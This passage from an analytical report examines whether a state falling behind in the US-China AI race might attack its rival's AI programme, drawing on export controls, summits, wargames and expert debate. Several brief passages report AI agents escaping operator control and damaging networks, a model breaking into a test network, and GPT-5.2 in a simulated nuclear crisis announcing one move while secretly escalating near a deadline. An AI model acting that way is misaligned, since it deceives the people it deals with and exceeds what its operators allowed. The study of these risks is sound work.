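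Tacit limits could weaken even if governments stayed as cautious as they are now. Each side learns these limits by watching what the other chooses to do, but an AI agent may go further than its operators intended. The victim would see the damage and might assume a government had ordered it. An attack on ordinary military computers could also spread to systems that control nuclear weapons, leaving both governments little time to sort out the mistake.

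More attackers could cause similar damage, too. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, found that the agents available in April 2026 put offensive hacking within reach of far more people, including those without special expertise. If a data centre then failed during a crisis, the leading state would have suspects besides its main rival. It might punish the wrong one, or hesitate so long that the real attacker escaped punishment. Either would make an unwritten limit harder to enforce.

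Stronger cyber tools could help a frightened lagging state avoid war, because in Schram's model a state that can slow its rival enough by limited means has no need to fight. But the leader in AI would probably also have the best automated defences, so the lagging state's cyber weapons might improve for a few years and then become useless when it most wanted them.

### Interference with AI programmes

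The most important interference in either country's AI programme so far is a public American policy. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the best chip China could buy with a licence in November 2026 was the H200, from Nvidia's second tier. It adds that on 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for chips in foreign data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to develop its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind.

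Export controls resemble sabotage in that American leaders want them to slow a rival's progress. But they damage nothing that China already has, and a later president could lift them. The leading state imposes them, so they are little evidence of how far a lagging state would go. If they keep China behind, they could also strengthen the fear that makes a preventive attack tempting, as the oil embargo did in Japan in 1941.

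The public record of China's actions consists mainly of theft and copying. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and software to benefit China. The next month Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It said they were doing this for distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Distillation can help a lagging company catch up cheaply, but it does not damage the original model. The accusation came from a competitor that wanted tighter export controls.

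Spying has not stopped the American and Chinese governments from dealing with each other. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned abruptly in 2026 over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. According to Bessent, the allegations did not come up when Trump met Xi on 19 November. That fits the view that states grudgingly accept espionage, though the omission of the subject from one friendly summit is weak evidence. CNAS, a Washington think tank, recommends in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. It also recommends that the government rehearse when and how it might intervene to keep China from building AGI.

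In a well-documented case from 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model. It later sued him for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million. No foreign government was involved, but the case confirms that a single insider can disrupt training at a major company. It also shows why sabotage by a state could be hard to recognise, since a hostile intelligence service would be happy for the victim to blame a resentful employee.

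In March 2026, days after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Amazon said that drones had struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that another strike had damaged a site in Bahrain. The sites provided ordinary cloud computing and were not known for training leading AI models. Iran's government was already fighting for its survival, so the strikes don't show that a state at peace would do the same. But they make it harder to believe that governments consider attacks on data centres taboo, as many consider the use of poison gas. If the United States and China share a rule against firing missiles at each other's data centres, it probably rests on their wider reluctance to fight each other.

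### How far apart the two countries are

The lead in publicly available models appears to be a matter of months. Much of the evidence concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many of the strongest are Chinese, so their lag behind the best models gives a rough idea of how far behind China is.

The AI Security Institute found that open-weight models trailed the best models on cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months in 2025, but by mid-2026 matched what the best models had done four months earlier, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The institute warned that this result did not show whether open models would reproduce the latest jumps. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, said in 2026 that China was three to five months behind, according to Defense One's report from a war game that the Center for Strategic and International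 Studies (CSIS) held for lawmakers. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that, by most assessments, China will have models comparable to the new American ones in slightly under a year, if it doesn't already.

A gap of a few months does not look like permanent subordination, which helps explain why neither government acts as though the contest were nearly over. But the same gap matters more when progress is faster. If the length of cyber tasks AI can complete doubles every eight months, a model that is four months behind can complete tasks about 71% as long as the leader can. If it doubles every 4.7 months, the figure is about 55%. China's relative ability could therefore shrink even if it stayed the same number of months behind.

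Public models may also be a poor guide to the true gap. The leading American companies have stronger models that they have not released, and Chinese companies may too. A government would care more about these than about public ones. A lagging government's fear would depend on what its spies told it about work inside the laboratories, and their estimates could easily be off by several months in either direction.

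### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. In September, Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents, but American officials kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the September meeting the countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

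Xi then visited Washington, and on 26 September the two governments agreed to set up the alert channel and speed up work on communication in military crises. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. The White House said the leaders had also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In their statements, "super intelligence" therefore means AI in general, including systems far too weak to give anyone a decisive advantage.

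Bessent said that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But as of November, nobody had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A working channel could still help in a crisis. If an AI agent escaped its operators and damaged the other country's networks, an immediate warning might persuade the victim that it was not under attack. The warning would be less convincing if the two governments were also secretly sabotaging each other.

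The leaders also want different things from the talks. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, he opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to deal with its security risks together. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) treats this as a difference in their approaches to governance. The difference is also to be expected from their positions in the race, since shared limits would constrain the leading country more than the one behind it.

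Bessent said after Shenzhen that the two leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This went further than the position Xi and President Biden took at their November 2024 meeting, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement reduces the risk that a machine will start a war, but humans would almost certainly decide whether to launch a preventive attack on an AI programme anyway. The Commerce Department had tightened the chip rules three days before the leaders met. They were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

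## What officials, experts and AI models do in simulated crises

American officials and analysts have practiced responding to a Chinese bid for AGI in Two Moonshots, an exercise that RAND ran six times and reported on in October 2025. Players advise the president in a simulated meeting led by the national security adviser. They first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for government support.

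Players who argued for a more aggressive response because they believed in a first-mover advantage were more willing to consider measures that would help American AI but could destabilise relations with China. Predd and colleagues also found that players who worried more about falling behind China wanted to slow China's progress or speed up America's. Those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

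RAND did not assign players their beliefs, so the beliefs may not have caused the recommendations. Someone who already distrusts China may be more likely both to believe in a first-mover advantage and to recommend a hard line, and changing the belief might not change the recommendation. Many of the proposals, such as more investment, looser energy regulations and access to classified data for AI companies, also broke no limit on interference. By the second turn an American company seemed to have won the race, so the players were not in the position of a state about to lose permanently.

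A second RAND scenario, Robot Insurgency, begins with a cyberattack that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who launched it. Players said that an attack by China would be an act of war, and the United States would have to act quickly to forestall Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If an AI agent had escaped human control, the United States would need China's help to lock down networks, which it could not easily get while mobilising against China. Players also favoured more aggressive responses when they were unsure whether further attacks were coming. In the second turn they learned that AI agents acting on their own had launched the attack, so a government that had mobilised against China would have alienated the country whose help it most needed. A failure at a major data centre could force the same choice on leaders.

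Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe the format of these exercises in their report on Robot Insurgency. Each lasts two hours, requires no preparation and has 10 to 16 players. RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times in 2025 with a total of 50 players. Seventeen were current or former officials, 11 of whom took part in the same run. The other 33 were analysts, including 15 junior ones. Notetakers recorded the discussions, and RAND staff then identified the issues on which players' recommendations depended. This produced a good list of what worried players, but did not measure how many of them would have ordered an attack.

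Rich Girven, who works on RAND's exercises, wrote in 2025 that their goal was "not prediction but preparedness". By then his team had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times. According to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, the total has since reached the hundreds. RAND plans to look for wider patterns once it has enough runs of each scenario.

### Games in which the other side can respond

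No team plays China in RAND's exercises, so American players never see a rival react to what they recommend. Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about the race to advanced AI, typically has four teams representing technology companies and governments such as the United States and China. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments in the game that think they are falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The game's developers say this concern has grown over time.

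This game comes closest of all the human games to the scenario of a lagging state that fears losing for good, and restraint sometimes fails in it. But the developers based their findings on facilitators' observations of 43 games over four years, and they don't give a rate of failure. They also designed the game partly to make players aware of catastrophic risks from AI. Players therefore begin in a world where transformative AI is within reach and a race is under way, whereas a real government would first have to be persuaded of both. A player who bombs a data centre also doesn't risk losing a real city, and may just want to see what happens.

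In July 2026, CSIS ran a war game in which members of two House committees played the US government against an AI agent playing the Chinese government. The scenario, described in CSIS's *Red Kraken*, was a Chinese quarantine of Taiwan in the summer of 2027. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten possible targets for cyberattack and won a target by placing at least three more tokens on it than the other side did.

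The agent first disrupted ports on the American West Coast for three to five days. When the lawmakers moved to protect the main transport hubs, it attacked ports again, along with the software and service companies that connect shippers with the military. In the last move, it corrupted the data that AI systems use to schedule cargo. An attacker trying to delay a rival's AI programme could adapt similarly, turning from well-guarded data centres to power suppliers, contractors and training data.

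The game can't show whether Beijing would keep to a limit, because its rules only let the agent choose where to attack. The agent could not fire a missile or leave the United States alone. CSIS also trained it on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 past Chinese cyber operations. That should make it fairly good at imitating what China has done before, but it had no examples of how China acts when it expects permanent subordination, because that has never happened.

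### Experiments that found restraint

Other researchers have found people surprisingly unwilling to escalate. In survey experiments published in 2019, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how the United States should respond to attacks carried out by different means. Respondents were consistently less willing to retaliate with force against a cyberattack than against other kinds of attack, even when they thought the attacks were about equally serious.

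This fits Schelling's argument that tacit limits rest on differences in kind. People don't judge attacks only by the damage, so a hacker who disables a data centre provokes a weaker response than a missile that destroys it. A frightened state could therefore carry out extensive cyber sabotage before it faced much public demand for war. But ordinary citizens do not decide how to retaliate, and a president with secret intelligence about a stolen lead in AI might judge the sabotage differently.

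*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, describes a wargame in which 580 players worked in teams as the leaders of a country in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. Some teams had a way to hack the rival's nuclear command system, and some learned that their own system might be vulnerable. A government that learns this has reason to fear losing its ability to retaliate, much as a lagging state might fear an AI that could disarm it.

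The vulnerable teams showed no immediate tendency to use nuclear weapons first. Teams that could hack their rival posed the greater danger. They were too confident that the hack would work, which encouraged them to attack the rival's nuclear forces more aggressively. Vulnerability added to the danger less directly, by leading some teams to consider giving commanders advance permission to launch or automating part of the process, either of which makes an accidental war more likely.

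The result is evidence against the idea that fear of being disarmed leads directly to a first strike, and it fits Burdette and Demelash's suspicion that the state with the lead may be the one to attack. But a government worried about a possible weakness in its command system can look for the flaw, fix it or build a backup, and may reasonably hope to be safer next year, whereas a state that expected its rival to reach superintelligence in three months would face a deadline and have no such hope.

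CSIS (2025) ran three wargames about cyberattacks on the United States. Players agreed that recovery at home came first, but disagreed about whether to retaliate sharply abroad. The researchers expect that players would respond with strong military force only after many deaths, and that fear of rapid escalation would restrain them more against a rival of similar strength than against a weaker one such as Iran. The games did not establish either expectation, and the researchers want to run more, varying the number of deaths, the certainty about who attacked, and the attacker's strength one at a time.

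Most of this evidence concerns how victims respond to attacks, whereas the main question about AI is whether a lagging state would attack. Restraint by victims makes war less likely after a breach, but it also gives a state less to lose by committing one. In the earlier calculation, a limit could survive the approach of a decisive advantage if the state that broke it suffered an immediate loss larger than its gain. A lagging state might conclude from Kreps and Schneider's findings that it could cripple a data centre by hacking and suffer little for it.

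### Crises played by language models

Language models can play far more simulated crises than people can, and researchers can read the explanations they generate for each move. But their moves are poor evidence of what leaders would do. The simulations matter chiefly because officials may one day ask such systems for advice in a crisis, and because they are an inexpensive way to find out which features of a scenario affect decisions.

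*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the largest recent study, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Both sides acted in every turn.

1. They assessed the situation and the opponent's credibility.
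2. They predicted the opponent's next move.
3. They announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match it.

The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They saw only descriptions of the actions, but Payne gave each one a number to measure escalation: 125 for nuclear signalling such as alerts, 450 for the use of tactical nuclear weapons, 850 for a threat of all-out attack and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to represent an accident, and only the side that made the choice knew this had happened.

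Nine games were open-ended, apart from a limit of 40 turns, and 12 had a fixed deadline built into the story. GPT-5.2 won none of its four open-ended games against other models, but six of its eight games with a deadline. Its typical highest level of escalation rose from 175 in the open-ended games to 900 in those with a deadline.

| Scenario | Deadline | Highest level GPT-5.2 reached |
|---|---|---|
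| Test of an alliance | No | 125–250 |
| Rising against declining power | No | 175–450 |
| Contest over resources | Yes | 450–725 |
| Military standoff | Yes | 850–950 |
| Threat to the regime's survival | Yes | 725–1,000 |
| Fear of a first strike | Yes | 950–1,000 |

GPT-5.2 reached 1,000, all-out nuclear war, in two games, but only because accidents escalated its choices of 725 in one and 950 in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out nuclear war deliberately, by the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike.

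A coming change in power did not by itself make GPT-5.2 escalate much, but an approaching deadline did, as repeated-game theory would predict. GPT-5.2 won six of its 12 games, all of them among the eight with deadlines. If deadlines had made no difference, the chance of this would have been about 3%. However, Payne acknowledges that he could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. The games with deadlines also included a threat to the regime and a feared first strike, which might have led the model to escalate even without a deadline.

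In one game, GPT-5.2 behaved like the selfish player in the theory of reputation, who cooperates until the end is near. It showed restraint against Gemini for 18 turns in the scenario about the regime's survival. In the 18th turn it announced a serious escalation but did much less. In the 19th, one turn before the deadline, it chose an expanded nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into all-out war. Gemini had noticed that its opponent's words and actions did not match, but predicted a conventional offensive. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 planned the deception, but either way its earlier restraint was a bad guide to the final turns.

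Payne also ran games in which one power was rising and the other declining. In all of them, models reasoned that they should act before the balance shifted. This is limited evidence that models would arrive at the logic of preventive war on their own, because Payne had told them in the scenario that the opportunity might not come again.

Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, but no model ever chose even the smallest. The most conciliatory action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of all actions. After one side took a nuclear-level action, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. The game's design makes these results less alarming than they look for any attempt to bargain over a coming shift in power. In Fearon's and Powell's models, both sides gain by avoiding a war, but the game gave a win to one side or the other, and a player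 that is going to lose anyway has little reason to accept slightly worse terms.

The three models also behaved very differently in the same situation. In the test of an alliance, a game between Claude and Gemini reached a threat of all-out nuclear attack, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The advice a government got in a crisis might therefore depend on which company's model it had bought. It could also change with the model's version, and GPT-5.2 is much older than the GPT-6.2 Astra that broke into the AI Security Institute's test network.

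In an earlier study, from 2024, Rivera and colleagues put several language models in charge of imaginary countries in simplified conflicts and found that these models also tended to escalate. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' decisions broadly resembled the experts' but could be more aggressive, and small changes to the scenario strongly affected what the models chose. The models also failed to reflect differences between the people they were supposed to imitate. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to its decisions.

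That last result is a serious problem for anyone hoping to use models as stand-ins for leaders. Bethmann hesitated in July 1914 while Moltke wanted war, and Kennedy was more alarmed by China's bomb than Robert Johnson was. A simulation that can't reproduce differences this large can't predict which side would win such an argument.

### What a direct test would need

In a direct test, players would govern the lagging state, and researchers would vary only how close its rival was to superintelligence. They might tell one group of teams that the rival was probably ten years away, another group two years and a third group three months. Every team would have the same nuclear forces, equally reliable intelligence and the same history, in which both countries had spied on each other and spoiled a few training runs but never openly attacked a data centre.

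The teams would choose from a list of actions ranging from doing nothing to missile strikes. Researchers would record whether a team went beyond what the two countries had tolerated before, and whether it used open force. Counting aggressive recommendations would not be enough, because a team that doubled its own spending on AI might be very frightened and still stay within every limit.

A second version could hold the time fixed at three months and vary how long the rival's lead would last. Some teams would expect to catch up within a year, and others would expect never to catch up. This would separate fear of a fast change from fear of a permanent one, which existing games tend to mix together. A third version could vary how well sabotage worked, to test Schram's prediction that a state has less need for war if it can slow its rival by limited means.

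Players should not know which turn will be the last. In a two-hour exercise with two turns, players face no consequences for their second decision, so they have a reason to break limits at the end even if the scenario has nothing to do with AI. Hiding the end would reduce this problem, and asking teams to return for another session would reduce it further, because they would face a rival that remembered what they had done.

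The test would also need many more teams than most games have had. Suppose 10% of teams would use open force when superintelligence was far away and 30% when it was close. Researchers would need about 62 teams in each of the two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With five people per team, that makes 620 players, slightly more than in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*. Six runs of an exercise could easily miss the difference, or find one by chance.

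Researchers could take parts of the design from existing scenarios. RAND's Cyber Surprise, run six times and published in March 2026, confronts players with a sudden Chinese lead in AI-enabled cyberattack. Researchers could vary the size and duration of that lead. In another game about Taiwan, players from government, the military, industry and universities decided how best to use a new AI tool (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, 2024, *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*). A version that tested restraint between AI rivals would make the rival's AI the cause of the crisis and let players decide whether to tolerate that AI.

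Finding the right players would be the hardest part. American officials can guess how Chinese leaders would react, but they bring their own assumptions about what Beijing fears and would risk. Retired Chinese officials and officers would be better, though they might be reluctant to tell a foreign research institute when their country would attack. All the players would know the crisis was simulated, and people who expect no real retaliation may be too willing to use force. Players who know that colleagues are watching may also be more cautious than a frightened leader meeting a few advisers in secret. These errors may not cancel out, so the share of teams that attacked would be a poor estimate of the real probability of war. A difference between the groups' attack rates would be more reliable, since all the teams would play under the same artificial conditions.

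## Expert assessments of a preventive attack on an AI programme

Experts disagree widely about how likely a preventive attack on an AI programme is. Some think rival states are already close to deterring each other by threatening to wreck AI projects. Others can hardly imagine a nuclear power going to war over a data centre. Much of the disagreement stems from different views on whether AI could disarm a nuclear power, whether rivals could see a breakthrough coming, how long an attack would delay it, and what Beijing expects to happen if it loses the race.

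### The argument that states would act

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which echoes mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, the threat of sabotage deters bids for AI dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already approaching this condition.

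MAIM is more demanding for a government than nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, whereas a state relying on MAIM has to act first, based on an estimate of what its rival's computers will be able to do later. The lagging state deters its rival by threatening a preventive attack, so if the leading state ignores the threat, the lagging state must either back down or attack.

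Katzke and Futerman start from the American case for racing to build superintelligence. Its supporters assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their survival first. If so, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival and have reason to attack it before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman allow three exceptions. Rivals might not realise that superintelligence would be decisive, but the case for racing assumes that they do. They might not know about the project, but it would probably be too large to hide. Or they might expect to win the race themselves, but then the United States could lose it.

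Katzke and Futerman expect an attacker to look for limited ways to strike data centres and chip factories, such as hacking, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons. They argue that having a non-nuclear option could make an attack more likely, because the attacker could hope to avoid full-scale retaliation.

Katzke and Futerman's argument is a strong criticism of people who want to race, but a weaker forecast, because they adopt the racers' assumptions without defending them. Their third exception may also describe the present. Chinese models are apparently only months behind, so Beijing has more reason to try to catch up than to gamble on war.

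In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, includes military strikes among Washington's options. The strikes would target the data centres that train and run Chinese AGI, possibly before China has built it. According to 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), he said that agencies such as the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start assessing what intelligence they would need. The French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* reports that he also calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

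A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would allow "Protective Actions" against states that tried to build superintelligence. Its drafters expect leaders who understand the danger to accept narrowly targeted air strikes if all diplomacy has failed. But those strikes would enforce a written ban that also bound the attackers, so the proposal is poor evidence of how a state would act if it wanted superintelligence for itself and feared only that a rival would get it first.

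### The argument for doubt

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr argues that the threat behind MAIM is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney reach a similar conclusion in their 2025 essay *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*. They argue that a nuclear missile launch is obvious and its effects are devastating, whereas AI progress is hard to observe and sabotage may only delay it.

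Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics in another 2025 essay, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defending deterrence as better than the alternatives without claiming it was certain to work. They argued that it does not require perfect knowledge of a rival's project or an exact, agreed line. That is a fair reply to the demand for precision, because a leading state that is unsure where the line is may stay well clear of it. But a lagging state has to decide when to attack, and the same uncertainty doesn't help it decide correctly.

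Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, also object on political grounds. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something "ostensibly harmless". Training a model looks like ordinary business, and a government that bombed a company for doing it would have to explain why to its own citizens and allies.

They do not rule out an attack, because a state might risk nuclear war to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as they think the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They consider this especially likely if the rival's leading AI systems were evidently going through an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI ever faster. The Cuban comparison also supports restraint. President Kennedy had photographs of the missiles, but he chose a naval blockade over the air strikes that some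 of his advisers wanted. A lagging government would probably have worse evidence and no measure like a blockade that could stop a training run.

Burdette and Demelash offer the most systematic assessment. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, summarises the published version of their RAND paper, which identifies four variables that affect the risk:

- how leaders expect the balance of power to shift
- how well each kind of preventive action would work
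- what each kind would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including demands it might make once it is stronger

Burdette and Demelash analyse three scenarios for preventive military action and consider war unlikely. They think the danger is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth, decisive military advantages, rapid change and a durable lead for whoever gets there first, and also believe that force can prevent this without starting an equally ruinous general war. They write that leaders who believed all this "might roll the iron dice".

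The framework helps explain why Katzke and Futerman are more worried. They concentrate on the first variable and set it near its maximum by assuming that superintelligence would be decisive. But a leader could expect a terrible shift in power and still hold back because an attack would fail or its consequences would be too severe.

### Why the leader may break the limits

Burdette and Demelash found in their working paper that preventive war is more likely to be waged to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, applies the finding to preventive attacks, which could include a single strike that does not lead to war.

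The earlier worked example illustrates why the stronger state has more to gain from using force, even if the weaker one has more to fear. The prize is worth 10, and fighting reduces a state's payoff by 2. Suppose the only state with AGI has a 0.9 chance of winning a war now, but would have only a 0.5 chance once its rival caught up. Fighting now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 to that state, while waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, so it attacks. Its rival has a 0.1 chance of winning now, so fighting is worth −1 to it, and it would do better to give up the prize without a fight.

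The leader would also know more than a state trying to prevent a monopoly, which has to guess whether AGI will work and what it will do. Once a state has AGI, it can see what the technology does and knows roughly what it would lose if a rival had it too.

In the same example, the leader does better to wait if the war cost rises above 8. A rival that could still destroy several of the leader's cities might impose a cost that high, so the leader's incentive to attack depends heavily on whether AI has weakened the rival's nuclear forces. Fear for Western Europe helped to restrain American leaders during the US nuclear monopoly.

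*Superpowers and AGI* follows the rivalry through phases that CNAS summarises as running from neither state having AGI to both having it. Each state either has AGI or lacks it, so there are four possible combinations. The table applies the arguments above to each.

| Who has AGI | Most likely motive for an attack | Main reason to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | The side that expects to lose wants to stop the other from getting there first | Nobody knows when either will succeed |
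| United States only | Washington wants to keep its monopoly, or Beijing wants to end it | China can retaliate with nuclear weapons, and the United States can do so on a larger scale |
| China only | Beijing wants to keep its monopoly, or Washington wants to end it | The same, with the roles reversed |
| Both | One side fears that the other is about to reach superintelligence | Both have much to lose and similar means of sabotage |

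If the leader may be the one to attack, its promise to use AGI peacefully is not enough to reassure the lagging state, which would also have to believe that the leader would let it catch up. Otherwise, the lagging state would have two reasons to act before the leader succeeded. It would fear what the leader might do with AGI, and it would expect the leader to attack the lagging state's programme soon. The second fear has some basis, because the United States is generally thought to be ahead and Stokes, an analyst at a prominent Washington think tank, has publicly asked it to plan for preventive strikes.

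A state trying to keep a monopoly on AGI would probably be better at hacking than its rival. It might therefore prefer covertly sabotaging the rival's training runs to launching missiles, for as long as the sabotage worked.

### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

James Fearon makes the strongest case against the premise that AI could bring a decisive military advantage. In his chapter for Perry World House, he writes that a state with AGI would need either a disarming first strike or a near-perfect defence to undo the effects of nuclear weapons. He thinks both are unlikely.

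Besides multiplying decoys, the target of a disarming strike could move its weapons out of reach. If submarines became easy to detect in the oceans, for example, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy anti-submarine forces could not get to them. The target's generals could also choose between plans by tossing a coin, which even a superintelligence could not predict. An attacker might disable the target's communications by hacking, but probably only temporarily, so it would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the target recovered.

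A perfect defence would be even harder to build. The target could use missiles that change course unpredictably, or deliver bombs without missiles. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences.

Fearon also denies that greater wealth would let a country overpower a nuclear-armed rival. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. Before nuclear weapons, he writes, conflict between great powers resembled a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. Now it is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can outbid the stronger one, and a government fighting for its survival would care a great deal.

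If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons favour restraint on both sides, because the lagging state has less to fear from losing the race and an attack is more dangerous for whoever launches it. He concludes that the chance of AGI bringing a decisive military advantage is too small to justify an intensive arms race or preemptive attacks.

The argument has two weaknesses as a forecast of restraint. First, it concerns what a state can do once it has had time to respond, and a government could not move its submarines to a lake or design a new torpedo in three months. Second, Fearon accepts that shorter timelines could be more destabilising by provoking panic.

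The other weakness is that a government can lose power without being invaded. Fearon himself expects AGI to make it easier for individuals and small groups to undermine trust in a society. If a rival state used the same methods, the Chinese Communist Party might fear for its rule even though its missiles were safe. The party would struggle to threaten nuclear retaliation over an online persuasion campaign if it could not identify who was behind it.

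Fearon thinks a deliberate first strike is unlikely even if AGI makes it more likely to succeed, because few leaders would consider it worth the risk. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will shoot first. His chapter therefore gives more reason to doubt a preventive attack in peacetime than a preemptive one during a confrontation over Taiwan.

In the same volume, the political scientist Karl Mueller emphasises that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, regardless of what it can really do. Miles Brundage, another contributor, warns that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. Fearon's reasons would prevent such a strike only if the leaders' advisers knew and believed them.

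### Whether a rival could see a breakthrough coming

A lagging state would have to learn what its rival had built, work out what it would soon be able to do, and decide when to act. Delaney thinks China could do much of the first, because he expects it to watch American AI closely and doubts that American companies can keep their technical progress secret from Chinese spies.

The other two tasks are harder. There is no obvious threshold for attacking, and Rendall and colleagues regard existing measurements of AI capability as imprecise and often wrong. They also suggest that the early stages of an intelligence explosion may already be visible, since AI agents now do a crucial part of AI engineering. If so, a process that is supposed to alarm rivals has begun gradually, and no government has attacked in response. Rivals may see each further step as a small extension of what they have already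 tolerated.

To see the effect of unreliable warnings, suppose an intelligence service warns of a decisive breakthrough in 80% of the years when one is coming and in 10% of the years when none is.

| Chance of a breakthrough this year, before any report | After a warning | After no warning |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 1% |
| 20% | 67% | 5% |
| 40% | 84% | 13% |

A lagging state that fears subordination above everything else, and would have an even chance of winning a war, should attack only if waiting carries more than a 50% risk of subordination. If the state had thought a breakthrough 5% likely before receiving a warning of one, the warning would not justify an attack. The same warning would justify an attack if the state had thought a breakthrough 20% likely, although a third of such warnings would be false.

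Overconfidence makes false alarms more dangerous. If the state believed it had an 80% chance of winning, it would see only a 20% chance of subordination from attacking. It would then attack at a 30% risk, even though the warning was more likely to be false than true. One in five real breakthroughs would come without warning, and the state would wait until it was too late.

Uncertainty can therefore prevent an attack or cause one. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* makes the same point without numbers. Not knowing what AGI will do could make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but leaders may also avoid great risks while they are unsure how large or near the danger is. In the calculation, which effect dominates depends on how likely leaders already thought a breakthrough was, so the same ambiguous report is more dangerous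 when everyone expects AGI soon.

*Against racing to AGI* describes how a rival might misidentify the data centre training a state's best model once that state had begun to hide its most advanced work. The rival might then fire missiles at the wrong building and risk nuclear war for nothing.

Sarah Kreps argues in the Perry World House volume that the long ambiguous period before AGI is the main danger, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed is itself dangerous because competitors cut corners. Transparency seems more helpful than speed for reducing the risk of a preventive attack. A faster race shortens the time in which leaders could make a mistake, but it also leaves them less time to check a warning.

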